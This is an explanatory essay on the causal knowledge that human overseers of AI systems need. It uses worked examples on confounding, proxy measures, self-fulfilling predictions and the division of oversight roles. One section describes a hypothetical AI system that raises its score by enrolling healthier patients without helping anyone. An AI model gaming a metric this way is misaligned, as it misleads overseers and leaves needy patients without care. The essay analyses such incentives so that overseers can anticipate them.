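# Do human overseers of AI systems understand cause and effect well enough to judge outcomes against objectives?

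## What it means to judge an AI system's outcomes against its objective

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when its behaviour or results are wrong. For example, a radiologist might check the output of a program that reads scans, or a recruiter might check a program that ranks job applicants. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields increasingly regard such oversight as a critical, and perhaps the final, safeguard against the risks of AI.

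An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor an AI system and intervene when something goes wrong. Overseers can do this only if they can tell success from failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, such as interpreting outputs and approving actions, but contain little on whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

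Saying that an AI system succeeded means that it caused the result the organisation wanted, not just that the result occurred while the system was running. Comparing the result with the objective is therefore not enough to judge success. An overseer also has to know what the system's actions change, what else changes the result, and how the result was measured.

### Objective, outcome and measure

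Suppose a primary school gives its pupils a reading app in which an AI system picks each child's next exercise. The **objective** is the state of the world that the people who deploy a system want it to bring about. Here, they want the children to become better readers. The **outcome** is what happens after the system acts, which here is how well the children read at the end of the year. Nobody can observe reading ability directly, so the school sets a test in June. The test score is the **measure**, the recorded quantity that stands in for the objective.

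Scores and reading ability can change independently. If the app drills children in the format of the June test, their scores will go up but their reading may not improve. If the app gets children to finish whole books but the test covers only spelling, their reading may improve while their scores stay flat. An overseer who looks only at scores will misjudge the app in both cases.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that researchers and practitioners tend to confuse what they want to measure with the measure itself, and that many of the harms from computer systems arise from the mismatch between the two. Their examples include school districts that use changes in pupils' test scores as a stand-in for how good a teacher is. Sometimes a measure appears to worsen while the thing it stands for improves. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, discuss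 systems that predict the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's medical need. Enrolling someone in a treatment programme can raise the cost of their care and also improve their health, so an overseer who took high cost as a sign of ill health would wrongly count the increase against the programme.

Optimizing for a measure widens the gap between it and the true goal. This is usually called Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where pushing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. Drilling children on the format of a reading test is weak Goodhart if it has no effect on their reading, and strong Goodhart if it harms their reading by taking up hours they would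 have spent reading.

### Causal models

A **causal model** is an account of which things change which others, good enough to say what an action would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill, which needs only three equations:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

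The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the gas connection, the igniter and the meat are each 0 or 1. If the knob is at 3 and everything else is at 1, the meat comes out at 3 (well done). A **causal graph** shows each variable as a point, with an arrow to it from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation. Here, arrows lead from knob to gas level, from gas level to flame, and from flame to meat. The graph contains less information than the equations because an arrow shows that one variable depends on another, but not by how much.

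An **intervention** sets a variable from outside, rather than observing the value it happens to take. (In this field, the word is also used in its everyday sense for an overseer's act of correcting or stopping a system.) Suppose someone overrides the grill and holds the flame at 1, regardless of the knob and the igniter. In the model, this replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1". On the graph, it erases the arrows that point into the flame. The meat now comes out rare, and the knob stays at 3. Although low knob settings and low flames normally go together, holding the flame down doesn't move the knob, because changes run only forward along the arrows.

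A **counterfactual** is what would have happened in the same case if the action had been different. For example, the meat was well done tonight, but it would have been rare if the flame had been low.

Grills are simple because the cook controls every input, but schools, hospitals and job markets are full of confounders. A **confounder** causes both the action and the outcome, so the two move together even where neither affects the other. In the reading app example, with invented numbers, two hundred children attend the school, and half have parents who read with them at home. Those parents also get their children to use the app.

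| | App users who pass the test | Non-users who pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Parents read with the child | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Parents do not | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| All children | 82 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

In this school the app has no effect on whether children pass. Among children whose parents read with them, 90 per cent pass with or without the app, and among the rest, 50 per cent pass either way. App users are ahead by 24 percentage points overall only because a larger share of them have parents who read with them.

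The repair is to compare like with like and then average over the school as it is. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula, in which do(x) means that someone sets X to x from outside and z runs over the values of the confounder:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Half the children fall in each group, so the pass rate would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70 per cent, whether everyone used the app or nobody did.

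The formula is correct only if parental reading is the sole confounder. Pearl notes that with a graph of this shape, no amount of data on these variables can confirm or refute that assumption. It has to come from knowledge of schools and families. An overseer who has the full table but is wrong about what affects reading will still misjudge the outcome.

### What kind of question an overseer answers

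Pearl sorts causal questions into a hierarchy with three levels, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining.

*Seeing* is about which things occur together, such as whether children who use the app score higher. The relevant quantity is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X happens to be x, which anyone can calculate from records.

*Doing* covers what happens if we act, such as whether scores would rise if the school gave the app to every child. This is written P(y | do(x)). Records alone can't show this, however many there are, because the children who use the app now are not a fair sample of all the children. A randomised trial can, because a coin flip rather than a parent decides who gets the app. Records can also show it when combined with a correct causal model, as in the calculation above.

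*Imagining* covers what would have happened otherwise. Maya used the app and passed; would she have passed without it? Even a perfect trial can't settle this. Say that half the children pass with the app and half pass without it. The app may make no difference to anyone, or it may help ten children pass and cause ten others to fail. The trial would give the same two percentages in either case, and nobody can rerun Maya's year. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each step up from seeing takes stronger assumptions or better data. An answer about imagining requires a full model of how the individual case works.

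An AI system meets its objective only if it brings about the intended result. Suppose a school uses an app to improve children's reading. Checking whether the children read well in June takes only observation, or "seeing". Judging whether the app met its objective also requires asking how well they would have read without it, which is a question about "doing" or "imagining". If they would have read just as well, the app did not improve their reading.

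*Impact evaluation in practice*, a World Bank handbook for people who assess development programmes, gives an invented example in which a government subsidises health insurance for poor rural households. The government will extend the scheme nationally if it cuts yearly health spending per person by at least $9 below what households would have spent without it. After two years, spending among enrolled households has fallen from $14.40 to $7.80, a drop of $6.60. The scheme has missed its target if spending would otherwise have stayed at $14.40, but has met it if rising prices would have pushed spending to $16.80 or more. The spending record is the same in both cases, so the government can't judge the scheme without estimating what households would have spent otherwise, which nobody observed.

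People judge causes by imagining what would have happened otherwise, and they do it without training. *Modeling How People Make Causal Judgments* (2021), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), describes two scenes with billiard balls. In the first, a brick blocks ball B's path to a gate, and ball A knocks B around the brick and through the gate. Most people say that A caused B to go through. In the second, the balls move in exactly the same way but there is no brick, and most people say that A didn't cause it, because B would have gone through anyway. The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg, one of the researchers behind that work, gives an everyday example in Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024). A small child who puts things in the shopping basket plainly means to help, but to know whether the child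 did help, a parent has to imagine the trip without the child.

So people can think counterfactually, but their conclusions depend on their **mental model**, the causal model they actually hold, right or wrong. Everybody has a decent mental model of billiard balls. It is much less obvious that a teacher has a decent model of how an exercise-picking algorithm affects reading, or that a doctor has one of how a risk score affects who gets treated.

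Some of an overseer's work requires only observation, such as applying a rule that flags any child whose score falls by ten points. But deciding how to respond to the flag requires a causal model, because the overseer has to predict how switching the app off or changing its settings would affect that child.

### Who counts as an overseer

The word "overseer" covers people with quite different jobs. A teacher who looks over each exercise before a child gets it is reviewing an AI system's outputs one at a time. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, and their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. The teacher has to judge whether this child would be better off with something else. If she looks back in June and asks whether a particular exercise held the child up, she has to imagine how the child would have done without it.

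A school board official who receives pass rates for forty schools, but never sees an exercise, is doing what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Her question is about doing, because she needs to know whether schools would do better or worse without the app. Confounding is her main risk, since her figures look like the bottom line of the table. Not everyone would call her an overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats monitoring system performance as a separate duty that an overseer may also have. The wider usage is better here because she too has to judge outcomes against an objective, and her mistakes affect far more children than one teacher's.

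Other people rate an AI system's answers as part of its training. A rater reads two answers and marks the better one. Engineers use many such marks to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers raters will prefer, and then adjust the system so that its answers score well with the reward model. Lists of overseers seldom include raters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common scheme with people in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (handling exceptions) and over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance), and the rater fits none of these roles well. Yet the rater judges outputs just as the teacher does, usually with less evidence. Nobody has acted on the answer yet, so the rater has no outcome to examine and has to predict whether the answer would serve its purpose.

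A rater's mistake also spreads, because the engineers build it into the system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Informativeness, like the parents in the school example, is a common cause, and it makes length appear to improve the answers.

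### How oversight fails

A child might end up doing a bad exercise that the app proposed, even though a teacher was there to prevent that. The teacher may have misunderstood the exercise, taking it for reading practice when it only rehearses the test format. Or he may understand such things well but have clicked "approve" without reading this one, the two-hundredth exercise of the afternoon. Or he may have read it, seen the problem and pressed "reject", but the button only files a comment.

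Sterz and colleagues distinguish these failures by making knowledge, self-control and causal power separate conditions of effective oversight, along with a fourth condition about the overseer's intentions. Their example of lost attention is someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. They use the term "pseudo-options" for options that give the overseer no real power, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Their knowledge condition is sensible and fairly undemanding. An overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, provided that he knows enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight.

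Whether human overseers understand cause and effect is a question about knowledge alone, but knowledge is hard to study separately from whether people use it. In a typical experiment on oversight, participants see an AI system's suggestions, some of them wrong, and researchers record which ones each participant accepts. A participant who accepts a wrong suggestion may have a faulty mental model, or may have a sound one and not have used it. The recorded response is the same in both cases. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion instead of searching for evidence themselves, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Gaube and colleagues usefully distinguish detecting a cue (noticing that something on the screen is relevant) from interpreting it (working out what it implies about the risk), but a record of accepted and rejected suggestions does not separate the two.

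Shorter shifts and fewer cases per hour may help a teacher who is tired, but they will do little for one who is mistaken about how children learn to read. To find out which problem a teacher has, one can remove the time pressure and ask what would happen to a child's reading if the teacher rejected a particular exercise, and why. Marking the answer right or wrong requires a correct causal model to compare it with, and somebody has to write that model down.

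## Writing down the causal model that a judgement needs

A causal model for judging one AI system on one task often needs only about six variables, and most of the work is choosing them. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to pick patients for a follow-up programme as they go home. Nurses visit these patients, check their medicines and book their appointments, and the hospital hopes that fewer patients will have to come back as a result.

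### Drawing the graph

A written causal model begins with the objective, worded so that someone could later find it true or false. "Better follow-up care" is not a suitable objective because it describes what the hospital does rather than the result it is trying to achieve. "Patients recover at home and don't need a hospital bed again" is good enough.

Next comes the action. The AI system doesn't treat anyone. It only picks names, so the chain from its action to the measure has several steps, and each needs its own arrow:

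- AI system's pick → nurse visits → health at home → return to hospital → recorded readmission within 30 days

The last variable is the measure, which should be defined precisely enough that two clerks would count the same patients. They need to know, for instance, whether to count a return to a different hospital or a return for a planned operation.

Then add the other causes. Many things affect a patient's health at home, but the ones to look for first are those that also affect the pick, because they are confounders. The obvious candidate is how ill the patient was on leaving hospital:

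- illness at discharge → AI system's pick
- illness at discharge → health at home

Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. This graph has no arrow from the pick to the care of the patients the system passed over, so it assumes that visits to one group don't reduce care for the other. That is probably false if the hospital is short of nurses. A nurse who knows the rota can point out the missing arrow, but only once the graph is written down. Testers can also score an overseer's own graph against a written one.

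An overseer can now put five questions to any claim that the system worked:

1. Did the action cause the change? Look for anything with arrows into both the action and the outcome.
2. Compared with what? Some group or period has to stand in for what would have happened otherwise.
3. Does the measure stand for the objective? Look at what else could move the measure.
4. What else did the action change? Follow the other arrows that leave it.
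5. When would the effect show? Each arrow takes time, and some take longer than the measure allows.

### A harmful programme that looks like a success

Suppose that the hospital discharges 1,000 patients, half of them at low risk of coming back and half at high risk. The AI system picks 500 for the programme: 400 low-risk patients and 100 high-risk ones. That leaves 100 low-risk and 400 high-risk patients with ordinary care. Without the programme, 10 per cent of low-risk patients and 40 per cent of high-risk patients return within 30 days. The programme makes things slightly worse, and adds 2 percentage points in each group. (All these numbers are invented.)

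| | Enrolled patients who return | Other patients who return |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 48 of 400 (12%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| High risk | 42 of 100 (42%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All patients | 90 of 500 (18%) | 170 of 500 (34%) |

An overseer who receives only the bottom row sees 18 per cent against 34 per cent, and will probably report that the programme cut readmissions by 16 percentage points. But the two rows above it show that both low-risk and high-risk patients did worse in the programme than out of it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

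It helps to split the 16 points into their parts. Had the 500 enrolled patients stayed out of the programme, 40 of the 400 low-risk ones and 40 of the 100 high-risk ones would have returned, which is 80 patients or 16 per cent. The other 500 returned at a rate of 34 per cent. So the enrolled patients had an 18-point head start before any nurse rang a doorbell, and the programme used up 2 points of it:

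observed difference (−16) = effect of the programme (+2) + difference between the groups (−18)

To estimate the effect across the whole hospital, the overseer can use the adjustment formula from the school example. If everyone joined the programme, 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 42 = 27 per cent would return. If nobody joined, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 per cent would.

This works because the hospital recorded each patient's risk. Otherwise, the overseer would have only the bottom row and could not calculate the other two from it. Recording risk badly is not much better. Suppose the hospital's risk label is wrong for one patient in five, whether or not the patient enrolled. Among patients labelled low-risk, 13.8 per cent of the enrolled and 25 per cent of the others return. Among those labelled high-risk, the figures are 27 and 38.2 per cent. The overseer correctly compares patients within each group but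 still finds an 11-point benefit that doesn't exist, because the mislabelled patients carry the confounding into both groups.

Comparison within groups also fails when everyone in a group received the same care. If the AI system had picked all 500 low-risk patients and no others, even good records would contain no low-risk patient with ordinary care and no high-risk patient in the programme.

An overseer can also make the subtler mistake of comparing patients within groups that the programme itself created. The programme might raise readmissions because visiting nurses notice problems and send patients back. Comparing only patients whose problems were noticed would then remove this effect from the comparison. The graph helps the overseer avoid this mistake by showing that risk at discharge comes before patients are picked, and so is safe to adjust for here, while "a nurse noticed a problem"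 comes afterwards.

The hospital can avoid this problem, when it is able to, by choosing patients at random. Five hundred patients chosen this way would include about 250 from each risk group. About 27 per cent of the 500 would return, compared with 25 per cent of the rest, so the overseer could see the harm from the raw rates without recording anyone's risk.

### What the comparison leaves open

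Hospitals often have no unenrolled group for comparison, so they compare patients before and after a programme. This can be badly misleading, as a programme in Camden, New Jersey, shows. Its staff used daily hospital data to find patients who were admitted very often, then sent nurses, social workers and health workers to their homes. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3 per cent of the programme group and 61.7 per cent of the control group had been readmitted. The adjusted difference was 0.82 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.97 to 7.61, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

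The share of patients in the programme group with an admission fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but it fell by about as much in the control group. Patients qualified for the trial partly because they had recently been in hospital a lot, and people selected at an extreme tend to move back towards their usual level, which statisticians call regression to the mean. When Finkelstein and colleagues instead used the period 12 to 18 months before the programme as the baseline, the share appeared to have risen by 29 points.

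Other evaluations take their baseline from a different population. *Evaluation of a modified community based care transitions model* describes a programme with 149 patients, of whom 6 returned to hospital within 30 days. At the two hospitals' usual rate of 15 per cent, about 22 would have returned, and the evaluation reports a 73 per cent decrease. But the programme excluded everyone who was receiving home care, which the evaluation notes may have favoured more stable patients. The bottom row of the readmissions table has the same problem. The programme may have helped, but the 73 per cent combines its effect with the effect of patient selection, in unknown proportions.

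Even a sound comparison can mislead about the objective if the measure moves for other reasons. A readmission can reflect a failure of care, or it can be the care that a patient needed. *Effect of Implementing Discharge Readiness Assessment in Adult Medical-Surgical Units* reports a randomised trial of protocols for checking whether patients are ready to go home. On wards where readmissions were already low, one protocol raised 30-day readmissions by 2.6 percentage points and lowered emergency and observation visits by 2.3 points. The protocol would look harmful to someone who counted only readmissions and successful to someone who counted only emergency and observation visits. Possibly about as many patients came back as before, but more of them were admitted. Whether that is good depends on how ill they were, which neither count records.

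The same caution applies to the invented programme. Its extra 2 points are a harm by the hospital's measure, but they are a harm by its objective only if the nurses weren't catching illnesses that would otherwise have gone untreated. To find that out, the overseer would need a more direct measure of health, such as deaths or the results of a later check-up. She would also have to follow the arrows to the patients the system passed over and check whether the nurses now had less time for them.

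Timing matters because the measure stops at a date chosen for administrative reasons. In the discharge trial, the effects did not extend beyond 30 days on wards with low readmission rates, but they were larger at 60 days on wards with high rates. *Safe homecoming intervention after hospital discharge* compared Swedish patients aged 75 or older who had received a follow-up service with matched patients who had not. Recipients had a lower risk of a first readmission at 90 days, but the evidence at other horizons was less conclusive. The study calls its findings exploratory, partly because it looked at several horizons and partly because matching can't remove a confounder that nobody recorded. Overseers who can pick the horizon after seeing the results will often find one that looks good by luck, so it is better to write the expected delay on the graph beforehand.

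### Past treatment: the asthma rule

The best-known case of a missing arrow comes from a mid-1990s project in the United States that used machine learning to predict pneumonia patients' probability of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks, which are hard to inspect, were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The project still decided not to use them on patients.

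A less accurate system that produced readable rules stopped it. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the project on the conference site of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), describes how the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. After some thought, the doctors said the pattern was probably real, because patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went straight into hospital, and often into intensive care.

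So the graph has two routes from asthma to death:

- asthma → death (raises the risk)
- asthma → intensive care → death (lowers the risk)

The records show only the combined effect of the two routes, and the effect of the care was larger. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home as "low-risk", without the care that had been keeping them alive. The prediction is accurate for patients who get the usual care, but the hospital needs to know what would happen to them without it, which is a question about an intervention.

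Repairing the rule requires knowledge from outside the data. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model, which graphs each variable's contribution, on 9,847 of the old pneumonia cases. The asthma pattern appeared again, and they propose either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it treats asthma as irrelevant, which the doctors wouldn't accept. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how much asthma raises the risk without aggressive treatment. Few asthmatic patients went without that treatment, so the estimate can hardly come from the records, the same problem as the empty cell in the readmissions example.

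The same model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation, earlier and more aggressive care, but call for further investigation. They worried about the neural networks because the project could have fixed the asthma problem in them, but nobody could tell what else needed fixing. They also warn against interpreting their own readable model causally, because it shows how the predictions come about, but the predictions still rest on correlations.

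Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on the objective. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many customers will die or need care it must pay for, given the care they actually get, so the estimate should include asthma's effect through intensive care. But the predictions need repair before anyone uses them to choose treatment.

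### The measure: cost in place of need

In the pneumonia case the recorded outcome was death, which is rarely disputed. In the next case the problem was in the arrow from the outcome to the measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that health systems across the United States used to choose patients for extra help. The study used the algorithm's scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

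The algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but its developers trained it to predict total medical spending in the coming year. It predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An overseer who checked predictions against recorded costs would have found nothing wrong.

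Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores against illness instead. At the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 per cent. The reason was a second arrow into the measure:

- illness → cost
- access to care and treatment by the health system → cost

Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The study's possible explanations include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. Ill people who don't get care generate low costs, and the algorithm gave them low scores. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, by the study's estimate.

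Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure mattered by training three new predictors in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each predicted. They then looked at the top 3 per cent of scores.

| What the predictor had to predict | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
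| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made predictions of spending somewhat less accurate. That would be a poor trade if the objective were only to find expensive patients. According to the study, predicting cost is partly reasonable because one aim of such programmes is to save money. The mistake was using cost as a measure of need without writing down what else affects cost.

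Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading", according to Morse's healthcare news article *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. It argued that health systems use many data elements besides cost when they select patients. That is a fair point about the design, but at the hospital in the study, at least, human review corrected only a little of the error. Doctors there saw further information about patients above a certain score and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those among them with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

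Choosing the patients who would benefit most from extra help is a causal problem, because it depends on how each would do with the help and without it. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most, which is another arrow in the causal model to question. In the invented follow-up programme that assumption is false, since the effect is the same 2 points for everyone, so even a perfect measure of need would not have helped the hospital choose whom to enrol.

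### The decision: predictions that come true

Overseers often monitor a prediction model after deployment by checking whether its predictions still match what happens. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show why this can miss serious harm. A prediction that guides treatment is itself a cause of the outcome that people later check it against:

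- prediction → treatment → outcome

The example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to patients near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has stopped treating the patients whom the treatment helped.

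An invented example shows the effect on accuracy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive either way. The centre used to treat everybody, so the model predicts survival rates of 40 and 70 per cent. Once the centre follows the model, 20 and 70 per cent survive.

The usual score here is again the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.65 before the change to 0.75 afterwards, because the two groups have moved further apart. The model therefore looks better than it did when the centre adopted it, even though twenty more people die.

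A falling AUC can be good news in the same way. If doctors give a useful drug to people with a high predicted risk of heart attack, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the predictions look worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which is which for a simple setting, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and now treats according to the model:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
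|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case is in the bottom row. An overseer who knows only that the AUC went up can't tell whether patients were helped or harmed. She also has to know what doctors did before they had the model, which is a fact about the graph and doesn't appear in any accuracy report.

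Another common check is calibration, which tests, for example, whether 40 per cent of the patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. In the example, only 20 per cent survive after deployment, so this check would raise an alarm. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was well calibrated on the old data and remains so once it guides treatment, then for every group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. An overseer who requires calibration both before and after deployment would therefore approve only models that have no effect on outcomes.

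The proofs cover a narrow setting, with one yes-or-no feature, one yes-or-no treatment and a uniform past policy, and real hospitals are more complicated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations, in which harmful models kept or improved their AUC without extreme treatment effects. They don't estimate how often this happens in practice, but it could happen with tools like the prognostic scores they mention for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

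They advise monitoring treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, and putting less weight on accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is a start, but it has the weakness seen in the Camden figures. They think the best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen care-givers get access to the model, others don't, and the overseer compares how the two groups' patients fare.

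### What the system gains by changing

The AI system's designers chose a score for it to maximise, and that score affects which patients it picks. The graphs so far have left this out. A **causal influence diagram** includes it by marking some variables as decisions, which the system sets, and others as utilities, which it is meant to maximise. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) uses these diagrams to work out which parts of the world a system has an incentive to respond to or change. "Incentive" here refers only to which policies score best, not to whether the system wants anything.

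Suppose that the hospital scores its AI system on the readmission rate among enrolled patients, the lower the better. The diagram then contains this path:

- pick (decision) → share of low-risk patients in the programme → readmission rate among the enrolled (utility)

The system can improve its score by enrolling healthier people. With 400 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients the rate is 18 per cent, and with 500 low-risk patients it would be 12 per cent, though no patient would be better off. Carey calls this an instrumental control incentive, which exists when the system can gain utility by influencing a variable. The system also has a response incentive, which exists when every best policy depends on a variable, here the patient's illness at discharge. Designers may want a response incentive, as when the variable is an overseer's instruction, or want to prevent one, as when it is a patient's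 race.

If the hospital instead scores the system on readmissions among all 1,000 patients, the system gains nothing by choosing healthy ones, because 260 patients return whichever 500 it picks. The hospital's original scoring may well have led to the lopsided enrolment that caused the confounding. An overseer with the diagram could have predicted that enrolment before any patient came back.

The arrows alone are often enough to rule an incentive out. If no path leads from the decision through a variable to the utility, the system can't raise its score by influencing that variable, though it may still affect the variable by accident. For example, when only enrolled patients count towards the score, the system's picks use up the nurses' time for other patients, but the loss of that time doesn't affect the score. Carey's term "impact incentive" covers both influence that serves the score and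 influence that is a side effect. An overseer needs to look for both, since a system scored only on its enrolled patients has no incentive to spare the others.

Carey's work is theoretical and includes no experiments on AI systems. It also describes the incentives of a system that finds the best policy for its score. A real system may not find that policy, or may pick up habits in training that the diagram doesn't contain.

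## Deciding what each overseer has to know

A hospital that has drawn its causal graph still has to decide which parts of it each overseer needs to know. A nurse who checks each of the AI system's picks, an analyst who compares readmission rates and an officer who answers to the regulator need to know different parts because they make different decisions.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues base their four conditions of effective oversight on its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. An overseer can reliably avert a harm only if she meets all four:

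- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its output and report the problem to the supplier.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose any of the available actions and follow through.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation in which she decides.
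- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Someone who overrides an admissions system because it ranks people of colour highly fails this condition, whatever he knows.

The first three conditions are also the ones Sterz and colleagues give for moral responsibility. On this view, a hospital that puts a nurse in charge of the picks but gives her no way to learn how they affect patients can't fairly blame her for the results. It might blame her anyway, and Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers sometimes become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations.

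To have epistemic access, an overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what the risks are, how she can influence the system, what each possible intervention would lead to, and which of those results is best. The nurse might know that the system has picked a fairly healthy man for visits, that a sicker woman will go home without them, and that nurses are allowed to swap the two patients. Whether she should swap them depends on how each patient would do with and without visits. To predict that, she needs a causal model, which a display of the system's inner workings won't give her.

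Knowing the system itself matters more when the overseer's job is to find out what went wrong. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) say overseers need to understand the system's inputs and outputs, its components, how these interact, and how the whole system responds to different kinds of change. They regard the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight. Searching logs for past errors, for example, works only if the reviewer can identify what happened.

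### How much is enough

Sterz and colleagues ask only for sufficient knowledge, and deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different jobs need different amounts. The requirement can be more definite for a particular decision. To decide whether to stop the follow-up programme, an overseer needs to know only whether it raises or lowers readmissions. To decide whether it is worth the nurses' time, she needs to know by how much, and to repair it, she needs to know which causal link produces the harm. She might never need to know how the AI system computes its scores.

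People who know too little often can't tell that they do. An overseer who sees only the follow-up programme's two overall readmission rates will feel well informed, because those rates don't show that illness affects the pick. It is therefore safer for the hospital to work out from the causal graph what each overseer needs to know than to ask overseers whether they feel they know enough.

### Dividing the causal model among people

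Gaube and colleagues separate oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs. Systemic overseers look at many cases together and redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations, and the example given is a hospital officer who uses patients' reports to order developers to retrain a model. One person can work in more than one layer, and a person in one layer can alert people in another layer to a problem.

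The framework doesn't cover how to divide a causal model, but it could be used to share out the five questions from the follow-up programme. Here the nurse is the real-time overseer and the analyst is the systemic overseer.

| Question | Who is best placed to answer | What they need from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Did the action cause the change? | Analyst, by comparing similar patients | The nurse's knowledge of what else affects the picks |
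| Compared with what? | Analyst | Permission to leave some patients out at random |
| Does the measure stand for the objective? | Nurse, who can often tell whether a patient needed to come back; compliance officer, who knows what the hospital promised | The analyst's count of how often this happens |
| What else did the action change? | Nurse, who knows the rota; compliance officer, who reads the complaints | The analyst's figures for patients outside the programme |
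| When would the effect show? | Analyst | A doctor's view of how fast patients recover |

However skilled she is, the nurse can't answer the first two questions from her own work. She never sees the same patient both with and without the programme, and she may never learn who came back.

No overseer needs to know the whole causal graph in detail, but someone has to combine what each of them knows. Suppose the nurse knows that the system favours healthier patients, and thinks this sensible because they keep their appointments. The analyst knows the two readmission rates, and the compliance officer knows that no patient has complained. All three have their facts right, but the hospital still believes that a harmful programme works. It discovers the harm only when someone adjusts the analyst's comparison for the difference in health that the nurse knows about.

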